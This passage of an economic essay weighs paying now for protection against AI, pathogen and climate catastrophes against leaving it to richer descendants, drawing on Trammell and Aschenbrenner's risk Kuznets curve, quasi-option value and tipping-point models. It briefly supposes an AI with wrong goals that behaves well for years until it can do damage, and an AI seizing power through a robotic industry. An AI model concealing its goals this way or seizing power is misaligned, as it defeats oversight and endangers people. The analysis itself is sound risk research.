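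The objection is right about the dates, but if the danger and the wealth arrive together, deferred protection with any lead time still comes too late. When the two dates move together, the result depends on the gap between them much more than on the calendar year. Deferral fails whenever the danger comes before the wealth or follows it by less than the lead time. If the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the wealth to six years after it, and protection has a 4-year lead time, deferred protection is too late in 75% of cases (six of the eight years), whether the wealth comes in 2030 or 2050. Someone who has no idea when advanced AI will arrive can therefore still use the test, as long as they have a view about the order.

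There are reasons to expect the wealth to lag behind the danger. A company can have a dangerous system in its laboratory before most businesses have adopted the previous one. Growth also takes time to add up. At 30% a year, compounded continuously as in the boom example, people are only about 3.3 times richer after four years.

Still, some of the wealth comes early. AI companies already earn large revenues, and cheap AI labour could arrive well before high incomes do, though whether it could do the safety research is a separate question. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion in late October, before the share sale. One percent of that is $1.3 billion, so for a safeguard at that price, W has already passed for at least one company.

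This weakens the sequencing objection, but it doesn't help the case for waiting, because if the money is already available, nobody has to wait for it. The richer-descendants argument then becomes a reason for the people getting rich from AI to pay now, which would also answer much of the complaint about unfairness to ordinary taxpayers.

They might not pay. Anthropic has long-term purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, and its seven founders control just over half of the votes on most shareholder matters. Companies also can't buy some protections, such as a treaty or a competent public inspectorate, and for those the relevant date is when governments have the money.

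### Forecasts that would weaken the objection

The objection is weakest if ordinary AI makes people rich long before dangerous AI exists. Systems like today's might spread through the economy for a decade, raising incomes and tax revenues, while AI capable of causing a catastrophe doesn't arrive until the 2040s. Suppose the wealth is usable in 2034 and the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2035 to 2055. A safeguard that is put off until 2034 and then takes 4 years to put in place would be too late only 15% of the time. Someone who accepts Erdil's date and also expects steady gains from AI before then has a good case for waiting.

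It would also be weak against a danger that depends on the boom. If an AI system could seize power only by controlling a huge robotic industry, people would have to build that industry first and would probably be much richer by then. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to an engineered pathogen, which needs no such industry.

If AI produces wealth more slowly than expected, the sequencing objection gets stronger, unless dangerous capabilities are slow to arrive as well. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who co-leads a Federal Reserve task force on AI, expects AI's economic impact to disappoint both utopians and pessimists, according to the Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed*. He argues that government policy makes health care, education and housing slow to adopt new technology. If he is right, the wealth will come later than enthusiasts think,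 but rules that keep AI out of hospitals won't delay a dangerous system in a laboratory.

If AI brings neither the danger nor the wealth, money spent on protection will buy little. The people who paid will have made a poor investment, but they won't have subsidised the very rich, because their descendants won't be hundreds of times richer.

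## Telling dangers of a transition from dangers that persist

Comparing dates works well for a danger that arrives all at once, such as a faulty AI system that goes into use in 2033. It works less well for engineered pathogens, because once enough people know how to make them, an attack could come in any year. Some of that danger may come before people are rich and some after, so late protection can still do some good.

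### State risks and transition risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called these two kinds of danger state risks and step risks in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* credits him with the distinction, though it notes a few earlier mentions. Asteroids are a clear example of a state risk. If nobody can deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen.

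The usual example of a transition risk is the first superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) describes the danger as a spike that rises sharply during or just after the AI's arrival. It then stops growing, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a system that works as intended can protect people from all other dangers. The second outcome is optimistic, and it follows partly from how McAleese defines such a system.

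We can distinguish a state risk from a transition risk by imagining that technology stops changing tomorrow. The state risk would keep accumulating, but the transition risk would not, because nobody would make the transition. Making the transition more slowly doesn't necessarily make it safer.

Delay makes a transition safer only if someone uses the time to reduce its risks. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, waiting exposes people to more state risk but gives them longer to find and reduce the transition risk. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research on controlling such systems would remove about one percentage point. Waiting would be far safer if the only other dangers were natural ones, which add only about 0.0001% a year, but it would stop being safer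 once all the other dangers together exceeded about 1% a year. McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain, and the one-point figure is little more than a guess.

Toby Ord took up the distinction in *The Precipice* (2020), and the EA Forum entry cites him for the claim that most existential risk comes from transitions. The reasoning is that natural dangers tend to be state risks, dangers of human origin tend to be transition risks, and human activity causes far more of the total. Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural dangers at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the risk from AI with the wrong goals at about 1 in 10 for this century, even assuming a serious effort to prevent it. But the inference is loose because people also create continuing dangers, such as the risk of nuclear war, which lasts as long as the arsenals exist.

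Bostrom made a similar comparison. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group discussion of his book, he judged the state risks of life before advanced AI to be low compared with the risk of the transition to it.

### Two mixed cases

**Misuse after deployment** is mostly a state risk. Suppose a company publishes an AI model that anyone can download and that can help design a pathogen. Every year that people have the model, someone might use it for an attack. Ten years later, a richer society could pay for faster vaccines and better monitoring, which would reduce the danger from then on. But the company couldn't undo the publication, so if a test would have shown that it shouldn't publish the model, it needed that test beforehand.

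A first system with wrong goals is purely a transition risk if it does its damage immediately. The useful precautions are then the ones developers take before switching it on. But the system might behave well for years until it has an opportunity to do damage. In that case, each month of use adds danger, and better detection methods could still find the fault years later. Developers also usually build a series of systems, each more capable than the last, and some of the later ones may arrive after society has become richer.

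Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a single AI company that faces both kinds of danger. Part of the danger accumulates with each month that an AI model of a given capability is in use, and part with each unit of capability that the company adds. Slower development therefore adds months of danger from use without changing the danger from added capability. A pause temporarily stops the danger from added capability, but the danger from use continues because people still run the existing models.

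Safety research reduces both parts in Gan's model, because what researchers learn protects every later system, but it takes time even for a rich company. In the numerical scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months to halve the hazard, and about 17 months to bring its most capable model under a limit of roughly 1% a month. These numbers rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example has a 75% chance of catastrophe during 18 months of full-speed development. Someone who thinks 75% is far too high can still accept the mechanism that the numbers illustrate.

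### How much of the danger can later wealth reach?

Suppose a danger has a 13.9% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next 30 years if nobody does anything. People can buy a modest protection now that halves the hazard from year 4 onward, or wait until they are rich and buy a much better one that cuts the hazard by 90% from year 12 onward. These numbers are invented, and the 13.9% total is the same in every row.

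| Kind of danger | No protection | Modest protection bought now | Better protection bought later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing, 0.5% a year for 30 years | 13.9% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| A single transition in year 6 | 13.9% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| Half of each | 13.9% | 7.7% | 10.4% |

Waiting is better against the continuing danger, even though it leaves people unprotected for 12 years. The better protection would be worth nothing against the transition, even if it were perfect and free, because it would come too late. In the mixed case, the modest protection is the better choice because it covers the transition.

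People could also buy the modest protection now and replace it in year 12, which would reduce the risk from the continuing danger to 4.8%. Whether that is worth the extra expense depends on how much the modest protection costs.

### Why a richer society might become safer

The table assumes that rich people will buy the better protection. In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect this.

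The model starts with a world in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology and nobody makes policy. Total risk is each level's hazard rate multiplied by the time people spend at that level, added up over all the levels. If people move through the levels twice as fast, they spend half as long at each one and face half the total risk. If they stop at some level, they face its hazard rate forever. Even at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is only about 1 in 22,000.

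Faster progress therefore reduces total risk, provided that technology eventually brings the hazard rate close enough to zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Nothing in this simple version explains why the hazard rate should fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety:

h = k × A^α × x^β

- h is the hazard rate, and k is a constant that sets its scale.
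- A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they spent nothing on safety. It grows at rate g.
- x is the fraction of that potential that people actually consume. They sacrifice the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky products.
- α measures how quickly danger increases with technology.
- β measures how strongly sacrifice reduces it. If β = 2, giving up 1% of consumption lowers the hazard rate by about 2%.

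The model also requires β to be greater than α, so people can lower the hazard rate without becoming poorer, by holding consumption steady and putting all the proceeds of growth into safety. If they couldn't, they would have to keep reducing consumption forever to survive.

At each moment, the planner compares the wellbeing lost from a little more sacrifice with the value of the future it saves. While people are poor, the planner sacrifices nothing, x stays at 1 and the hazard rate rises at αg a year. Eventually people are rich enough, and the technology dangerous enough, for the planner to start making sacrifices. If η is greater than 1, the hazard rate then falls towards zero quickly enough for people to have some chance of surviving indefinitely.

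Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve. Economists already use the term "environmental Kuznets curve" for the pattern in which pollution gets worse and then improves as a country develops.

The condition on η is strict. At η = 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and the total risk still grows without limit. Below 1, the hazard rate settles at a positive level. In both cases, a catastrophe eventually happens, even with the best policy.

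### What the numbers imply for waiting

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses η = 1.5, ρ = 0.02, growth of 2% a year, α = 1 and β = 2. The first year can stand for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 for the present. The hazard rate is about 0.1% a year now and peaks at a little under 0.2% around year 100, or about 2049, when the planner starts to make sacrifices. The chance of long-run survival from the present onward is about 65%.

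The earlier worked example, which used the same η, ρ and level of consumption, helps explain why the planner pays nothing today. In that example, giving up 1% of one year's consumption was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by at least 3.3 to 5 in 100,000, depending on future growth. In the simulation, the same sacrifice lowers a hazard rate of 0.1% by a fiftieth, or about 2 in 100,000, which is too little to justify it.

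By the same arithmetic, the planner would already be paying if today's hazard rate were above roughly 0.2% a year. Many people who worry about AI think the danger is considerably higher. On their estimates, the model implies paying now, even though people aren't yet rich.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the advice to spend nothing at first also comes partly from the shape of the formula. If the first small sacrifices are extremely effective, the planner makes some from the beginning, even while the hazard rate is still rising. Real protections probably include a few that are cheap and very effective, and the flat part of the curve doesn't justify delaying those until 2049.

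After the peak, safety improves slowly. The formulas, with the simulation's values, imply that the hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Consumption grows by 0.8% a year instead of 2%, because most of the gain from new technology goes into safety. Only about 8% of the total risk from now on, measured by accumulated hazard, comes before the peak. The rest falls on people who will be rich enough to deal with it, so the simulation is close to an ideal case for deferral.

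AI may not resemble that case. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader asked why the graphs covered centuries when people usually discuss AI risk over 20 to 100 years. The reader added that in one graph, faster growth seemed to increase the risk over the first century. If most of the danger from AI comes in the next 20 years, a gradual decline in risk after 2049 would do little to reduce it.

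Defenders of deferral can reasonably reply that people in the simulation are only about 65% richer at the peak than they are today. At 30% growth, they would reach that level in less than two years, so the change in attitude could come early in an AI boom. But they would still have to wait for whatever they bought to be ready, and in this model the technology would become more dangerous just as fast.

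### The benefit of skipping ten years

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also calculate what happens if technology jumps ten years ahead overnight. People skip a decade of danger, with a hazard rate that starts at 0.1% and rises by 2% a year. The accumulated hazard they avoid is:

0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1) / 0.02 ≈ 0.011

The chance of survival is therefore multiplied by e^0.011, or about 1.011. Since it was 65% before, it rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

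This benefit is real, but a modest transition risk would cancel it. If the work needed for the jump carried an extra one-off risk of more than about 1.1%, the jump would lower the chance of survival. Someone who wants to speed up AI to get rich and safe sooner would have to believe that speeding up adds less risk than that, or that the danger people escape is much greater than 0.1% a year.

A further condition is that everything has to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology speeds up but safety improves only with the passage of time. Hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and the factor 1/(1 + t)² stands for policies and tools that nobody can hurry. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, people have about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows like the 1.5th power, they have no chance. Laws, institutions and trained inspectors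 may well improve at a similarly fixed pace, in which case a boom in technology would outrun them.

### When the step itself is dangerous

In the formula so far, it makes no difference to the hazard rate how quickly technology is changing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a frontier virology lab and an AI with an unknown but immediate impact as examples where it would. To cover these, they add the speed of progress, s, with its own exponent:

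h = k × A^α × s^ζ × x^β

If people develop a given range of technologies twice as fast, the hazard rate is 2^ζ times as high, but they spend half as long in that range. Without policy, this multiplies the total risk over the range by 2^(ζ−1). The total risk falls if ζ is below 1, stays the same if ζ is 1 and rises if ζ is above 1.

The case where the exponent ζ is 1 is like a set of experiments that each carry a fixed risk. Doing them sooner changes when people face the risk but not the total amount, as in Jones's models of AI risk. If ζ is above 1, running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another, perhaps because nobody has learned from one before starting the next.

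With the best policy, speed helps over a wider range. Once the planner has begun making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers total risk whenever:

ζ < 1 + β / (η − 1)

With β = 2 and η = 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. The table uses these values for a short period in which progress is twice as fast.

| ζ | Change in total risk with no policy | Change in total risk with the best policy, after sacrifices begin |
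|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 0.50 | × 0.50 |
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 0.54 |
| 1 | × 1.00 | × 0.57 |
| 2 | × 2.00 | × 0.66 |

(Survival is only possible in this version if α + ζ is less than β, so the higher values of ζ need a low or negative α.)

When faster progress raises the hazard rate, each sacrifice of consumption prevents more harm, so the planner makes larger ones. In this model, a sacrifice also reduces every risk present at the time. For example, if halving the risk from an experiment requires halving consumption while it runs, running two experiments at once would require one period of low consumption instead of the two needed to run them in sequence.

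Some safety work covers several dangers at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for example, covers every laboratory in the area, however many are working. But twice as many laboratories need twice as much protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore call this part of the paper "in no sense a thorough study" and draw only two limited lessons from it. The first is that the effect of speed on transition risk remains ambiguous even with good policy. The second is that good policy can widen the conditions under which speed helps, to the extent that one safety effort covers several dangers at once.

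The wider range also applies only once the planner starts making sacrifices, which in the simulation is about 25 years from now. Until then the threshold is still 1, so the column without policy may be the better guide to an AI boom in the next few years.

That column depends heavily on ζ when the acceleration is large. If growth rose from 2% to 30%, a fifteenfold increase in speed, then with no policy, total risk over the same technologies would fall by almost three quarters at ζ = 0.5 and almost quadruple at ζ = 1.5. I know of no reliable way to choose between those values for AI, and people who confidently claim that acceleration raises or lowers total risk are usually assuming one of them.

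How fast to take a step is also a separate question from whether to take it at all. A complete halt gives the lowest transition risk, because it avoids the risk of building a dangerous technology. The calculations about speed apply to steps that people will take anyway.

### The 2025 revision

In the abstract of the December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put their conclusion differently. They now criticise research that treats stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, progress can lower risk by bringing technical solutions sooner, by making people rich enough to want more safety, or both. The growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, people don't have to choose between higher consumption and safety.

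In 2024, the paper emphasized that faster progress usually lowers risk or leaves it unchanged, except where policy fails badly or speed adds danger directly. The limit of this claim is easier to see with a best growth rate, because growth above that rate does involve a trade-off. Growth of a few percent a year may well be below the best rate, and growth of 30% could be above or below it.

Neither version of the argument gives much reason to delay protection against a particular transition, because the technical solutions and the greater willingness to pay both come with progress and may arrive after the transition.

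### Whether safety will come with wealth

The time of perils hypothesis is the idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and that a safer one will follow. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2022 that its supporters had mostly asserted it without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this was true of the earlier literature, and offer their model as a defence.

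The hypothesis greatly affects how much protection is worth. If the hazard rate is the same every year forever, removing one year's risk adds one year to humanity's expected future, whether the rate is 0.1% or 1%. At 0.1%, people can expect another 1,000 years, so removing a 0.1% chance of losing them adds one year. But if the danger is temporary, the same reduction could save an extremely long future.

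Thorstad's objection weakens the case for deferral at least as much as the case for spending heavily on protection now, which it is often used against. People who leave a danger to richer descendants expect them to reduce it, so if wealth doesn't lower the hazard rate, they have no reason to wait. Early protection doesn't need such a long future to be worthwhile. In the worked example, an unavoidable extinction risk of 1% a year raised the threshold for paying only from 5 to 7.5 in 100,000.

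Thorstad also criticised the model in an earlier draft of the paper, by Aschenbrenner alone, which made the danger depend on how much people produce. The current model makes it depend on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it survives the criticism. It does at least show that a time of perils doesn't require a long list of lucky events. But the result still depends on η being greater than 1 and on safety spending being effective enough to overcome the growing danger. Aschenbrenner allowed in his earlier paper that under less favourable conditions a catastrophe might be impossible to avoid. I think the current model weakens Thorstad's doubt without answering it, because there is decent evidence that η is above 1 but much less about how well money buys safety from technologies that don't exist yet.

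Carl Shulman, who writes on existential risk, has raised a different objection, that people often take these risks because of rivalry rather than poverty. The planner in the model decides for everyone and has no rivals, so it would never build nuclear weapons as a deterrent, however poor it was. Yet the United States built them when it was the richest country in the world. If countries or companies take risks to avoid falling behind, making them all richer doesn't remove the motive. It might even strengthen it, since the winner would gain more in a larger economy.

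Anthropic's policy of not slowing down on its own fits this account fairly well. Whatever the reason for it, the company doesn't lack money.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) accept that risk might follow a Kuznets curve, but give two reasons it might not. People might fail to coordinate, which more wealth wouldn't obviously solve. Or an AI's values might become fixed before anyone recognised the danger, in which case more wealth would arrive too late.

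Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge much of this. They cite Shulman and Thornley (2024), who argue that the world's response to existential risk is far from the best one even at a conventional discount rate, and they say that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster growth. They reply that the failure would have to be severe and lasting enough to outweigh the safety that wealth brings. A government that pays for protection ten years late still benefits from being rich when it does. This is a reasonable answer for a continuing danger, where a ten-year delay adds ten years of risk. But if the danger comes from a transition in the third of those years, even a short failure can be fatal.

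In the model without speed effects, a higher peak in the curve makes it more valuable to spend less time there. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post, suggests that hurrying over the peak may stop being sensible if the peak is very high, as it might be with advanced AI, but this is wrong within that model. The post also raises the option of flattening the peak by putting a larger share of resources into safety while growth continues, which is usually what people who want early protection are asking for.

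Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways wealth makes people safer in their model. They would support measures to reduce risk today when these are well targeted and do little to slow general progress. A test that a company must pass before it switches on a new kind of system could meet both conditions. A slowdown of all research probably wouldn't, and it would prolong every continuing danger.

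## What climate policy shows about delay and irreversible damage

Climate economists have argued since the early 1990s about whether to leave a problem to richer descendants. Cutting emissions costs money now, while most of the benefit comes decades later, to people who will probably be richer. Some of the damage will be permanent, and economists have built models to estimate how far that weakens the case for waiting. Many official climate scenarios already leave richer successors the large cost of removing carbon dioxide from the air.

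### The case for gradual action

The American economist Thomas Schelling thought of emissions cuts as a transfer of income between people. Pure time preference applies when someone postpones her own consumption, so Schelling (1995), in *Intergenerational discounting*, gave it little or no role in deciding what to give to others. He did think growth mattered, because societies rarely take money from the less well-off on purpose to give it to the better-off, and paying to protect richer descendants would do that. This is the fairness version of the richer-descendants argument.

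Schelling himself weakened that complaint five years later. In *Intergenerational and International Discounting* (2000), he pointed out, as Revesz and Shahabian later did, that for at least the first 50 years the money would go from richer countries to poorer ones, and he compared it to foreign aid. That makes it worth comparing with other kinds of aid, because poor people alive now may need help more than their descendants will.

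William Nordhaus reached a similar practical conclusion by comparing emissions cuts with other investments. He recommended a "climate-policy ramp", with modest emissions cuts at first and sharp ones later. He argued that as long as ordinary investment earns a good return, people should invest mostly in equipment, technology and education, and cut emissions harder as the damage grows relative to the economy.

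Nordhaus also objected to the near-zero ρ in Stern's review, using an example quoted in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs. Stern*. He imagined scientists finding a wrinkle in the climate system that would cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onward. He calculated that, by the review's method, people today should be willing to give up 15% of a year's world consumption, or about $7 trillion, to remove it, and he called this absurd.

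Nordhaus's wrinkle example is a good argument against a very low ρ, but it has little to do with richer descendants. The damage is a fixed share of output, so it grows as people get richer, and with η = 1 (the review's value) this growth exactly cancels growth discounting, leaving only ρ. At a ρ of 0.1% a year, the discounted losses after 2200 add up to hundreds of years' worth of damage, compared with less than four years' worth at 1.5%. Someone can therefore agree with Nordhaus about the example and still reject the claim that wealth makes protection less urgent.

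These choices greatly affect policy. The social cost of carbon is the total damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, discounted to the year of emission. According to the Cato Institute, the US government put it at $7 or less during Donald Trump's first term and at $190 under Joe Biden, and much of the increase came from the discount rate.

### Damage that money can't replace

One reply to Schelling and Nordhaus is to accept their discount rate but question the prices. Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner pointed out in *Discounting and relative prices* (2007) that if ordinary goods become plentiful while a natural good stays scarce, the natural good becomes more expensive relative to them. An analyst should therefore value future damage at the future price before discounting it. If the price rises fast enough, a future loss counts for as much as the same loss today, or more.

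Suppose people get wellbeing from consumption and, separately, from a forest that stays the same size. As they get richer, an extra dollar gives them less wellbeing, but the forest gives them as much as before, so the amount they would pay to keep it rises at the rate ηg. Growth discounting reduces the value of those dollars at the same rate, so the two effects cancel.

In the earlier example of a 20-year AI boom, an extra dollar ends up counting for 1/8,100 as much as it does today. Someone who would pay $10 today to keep the forest would therefore pay $81,000 at the end of the boom, which is $10 again after discounting for growth. If the forest is shrinking, each remaining hectare matters more, so the future loss counts for more than $10.

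The result depends on how well other goods can replace the forest. If a rich society could get everything it valued about the forest from parks and films, the forest's price would not rise and growth discounting would apply in full. Hoel and Sterner also note that scarcity changes the discount rate. The size of that change depends on technology and people's preferences, so nobody can calculate the correction from the growth forecast alone.

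Sterner and Persson used this reasoning to defend strong climate policy in *An Even Sterner Review*. They had no strong objection to Stern's low discount rate, but argued that rising relative prices could justify his conclusions without it, especially since earlier estimates had probably undercounted damage outside markets. Because they keep growth discounting and still find a large value for early protection, their argument is useful to anyone who finds disputes about ρ hard to settle.

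If the forest is gone, though, the rich person's $81,000 measures how much she has lost, but she can't pay anyone to restore it.

### Quasi-option value

When an action might cause a permanent loss, people may gain by waiting to learn more before they act. Economists call this gain quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) developed the idea for natural areas that someone might build on, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

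Suppose acting now brings a gain of 10 today. Later it will bring either another 10 or a loss of 24, with equal probability. People who wait will learn which it is before they decide, but they give up today's gain.

| Choice | Total if harmless | Total if harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way to stop the harm | 20 | −14 | 3 |
| Wait, and act only if it is harmless | 10 | 0 | 5 |
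| Act now, and stop the harm once it shows | 20 | 10 | 15 |

Acting now has a positive expected value of 3, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve it. Someone who forgot that she would learn more would value waiting at 0, because acting later with no new information would have an expected value of 5 − 12 = −7, and she would decline. The chance to learn raises the value of waiting to 5. That increase of 5 is the quasi-option value, and it is more than the 3 she would get by acting now. The calculation uses only expected values, so the result doesn't depend on her being cautious by temperament.

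If the harm can be stopped, acting now is worth 15 and waiting leaves her 10 worse off. So neither uncertainty nor the possibility of harm is by itself a reason to hold back.

If the action is harmless, she can have the later gain of 10 either way, so it doesn't affect the choice between acting now and waiting. She should act now only if today's gain is larger than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. With a gain of 10, the probability would have to be below about 42% for a loss of 24, and below about 0.4% for a loss of 2,400. The argument therefore matters a great deal for technologies that might cause an existential catastrophe, but there it also depends on estimates of small probabilities that nobody can check.

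The information also has to arrive while people wait. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn the consequences over time, whether or not anyone developed the land. In the example, if only acting can reveal the harm, waiting is worth 0 and acting is worth 3.

A middle course may be to try the action at a tenth of the scale. People then gain 1 today and risk a loss of 2.4, and if the trial goes well they can still collect the full 10 later. The expected value is 1 + 5 − 1.2 = 4.8, nearly as good as waiting for free information. This assumes that a small trial does little harm, which is reasonable for clearing land but doubtful for releasing a pathogen or an AI system that can copy itself. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some standard conclusions need changing when people can choose how much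 to develop, rather than only all or nothing.

### Money spent on protection is irreversible too

The same reasoning can favour waiting to buy protection. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, and gives the example of equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. A country that replaces its power stations and then finds that climate change is milder than expected can't get the money back.

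Suppose a safeguard costs 4 and prevents a loss of 10 if a danger is real, and there is a 50% chance that it is. Buying it now has an expected value of 5 − 4 = 1. Waiting would be better if people could first find out whether the danger was real and the safeguard would still work perfectly. They would then buy it only if the danger was real, for an expected value of 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3.

But a late safeguard often prevents less. In this example, waiting is better only if the late version still prevents more than 60% of the loss. If the damage is complete before anyone knows that the danger is real, waiting gains nothing and people should pay for the safeguard now. The reasons to wait and the reasons to act early both get stronger when people expect to learn a lot, so the prospect of more evidence doesn't by itself justify waiting. The choice depends on whether the evidence will come in time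 to use it.

It also depends on what people can do with a safeguard they turn out not to need. If they could sell it for the full 4, buying now would also be worth 3, so they would lose nothing by not waiting. Computers that a government buys to test AI systems would keep some of their value if the systems proved harmless, but a factory built to make chips that only a particular treaty required would probably keep very little.

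For climate change, the two kinds of irreversibility last for different lengths of time. A power station wears out after some decades, and its owner can then choose what to replace it with, but greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for hundreds of years. This difference favours cutting emissions early, though a country that builds too much too soon still loses money.

### Tipping points in economic models

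A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts into a different state. Many economic models treat climate damage as depending only on the current temperature, so cooling the planet would undo the damage. That assumption fails for damage from tipping points. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2015) uses a model in which warming makes a tipping event more likely, but later cooling doesn't reverse an event that has begun.

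*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a climate threshold at an unknown temperature. Each time the planet warms without tipping, the policymaker learns that the threshold is above the current temperature. She learns this by risking tipping, and would learn nothing about higher temperatures if she held the temperature constant. In the model, the possibility of tipping lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

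*Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) modelled three tipping points that affect one another. Including them nearly doubled the best carbon tax today and lowered peak warming under the best policy by about 1°C. It also raised the cost of delaying that policy until mid-century by nearly 150%.

Cai, Judd and Lontzek's DSICE model treats both the economy and the climate as uncertain. Each tipping process has five stages of random length, according to *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020), a review of this literature. The three researchers report the social cost per ton of carbon, and dividing it by about 3.7 gives the cost per ton of carbon dioxide. For 2005, that cost was about $17 with economic risk alone and about $34 with a tipping point as well. Other plausible assumptions about tipping raised it to about $97. The researchers stress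 that these high values came from bad events that fell short of catastrophe.

*Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016) adds five tipping points to a version of this model: the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, a more persistent El Niño, and a reorganisation of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. Their probabilities come from a survey of climate scientists.

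Each of the five modelled tipping events permanently cut world GDP by 5% to 15%, and all five together cut it by 38%. Because the losses were uncertain and built up slowly, the expected loss was only 0.53% of GDP in 2100 and 1.89% in 2200. Even so, including these risks raised the social cost of carbon from $15 to $116. On the best path, fossil fuel emissions ended by 2050, and the chance of at least one tipping event by 2100 fell from 46% to 11%.

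| Model | Tipping points | Effect of adding them |
|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Traeger (2016) | 3 | Best carbon tax today nearly doubles |
| Cai and colleagues (2015) | 1 | Social cost of carbon rises from about $17 to $34 |
| Cai and colleagues (2016), with new preferences | 5 | From $36 to $116 |
| Cai and colleagues (2016), with standard preferences | 5 | From $15 to $28 |
| Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* | 8 | From $52 to $65 |

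The two rows for the 2016 paper differ because of the discount rate. In the Ramsey rule, η describes both how much people dislike inequality over time and how much they dislike risk. The 2016 model separates the two, raising risk aversion from 1.45 to about 3.1 and lowering aversion to inequality over time, which determines growth discounting, from 1.45 to about 0.67. At 2% growth, growth discounting falls from 2.9% a year to 1.3%, so a loss a century away counts for almost five times as much.

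With all five tipping points included, the paper finds that discounting less for the fact that later people will be richer raises the social cost of carbon from $28 to $104. Stronger risk aversion adds only another $12. The change in discounting therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total increase from $15 to $116. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek have evidence from financial markets for their parameter values, but someone who holds a high η for ethical reasons could accept all their climate science and still want much weaker policy.

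In their model, the incentive to pay also changes once an irreversible event has started. The social cost of carbon usually drops, because people can no longer avoid that loss, but it can rise if the event makes a worse one more likely. For example, it jumps when Greenland's ice sheet tips, because the meltwater increases the danger to the Atlantic currents, and it falls sharply when the currents then shift. A society that becomes rich after the event may have plenty of money for prevention but be able to prevent less of the damage.

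### Why some estimates are so modest

The 2021 estimate by Dietz and colleagues is much smaller than the one from 2016. They reviewed 52 papers, chose those with a realistic basis in physics, and combined how those papers treat eight tipping points in a single model. With η = 1.5 and ρ = 1%, the tipping points raised the expected social cost of carbon by 24.5%. More than half of the increase came from possible methane release from the ocean floor, and about a third from thawing permafrost.

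Two of the eight lowered it. Weaker Atlantic currents, for example, would reduce warming in parts of Europe. Amazon dieback raised it by only 0.1%, because the model counted only the carbon from the dying trees and not the other things people would lose with the forest.

When Dietz and colleagues varied all their main assumptions together, tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by 43% on average and at least doubled it in about a tenth of the runs. The results also depend heavily on whether warming lowers income in a given year or slows growth itself. If all the damage slowed growth, the social cost of carbon would be thousands of dollars, and tipping points would raise it by another 87%.

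Critics concentrated on a different figure, the model's estimate that the eight tipping points together would reduce world consumption by only about 1.4% if the planet warmed by 6°C. Keen, Lenton and colleagues replied in *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled* (2022) that this made no sense. The Earth was last that warm about 40 million years ago. They also objected that in one of the model's source studies, losing the Atlantic currents raises world GDP, while other research predicts a catastrophic fall in food production.

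Dietz and colleagues answered in *Reply to Keen et al* (2022) that the 1.4% is the additional damage from tipping points, on top of the much larger damage from warming. They agreed their numbers were probably too low, because the literature leaves out some tipping points, some connections between them and many kinds of harm. They also said the latest evidence doesn't support the assumption that all damage slows growth.

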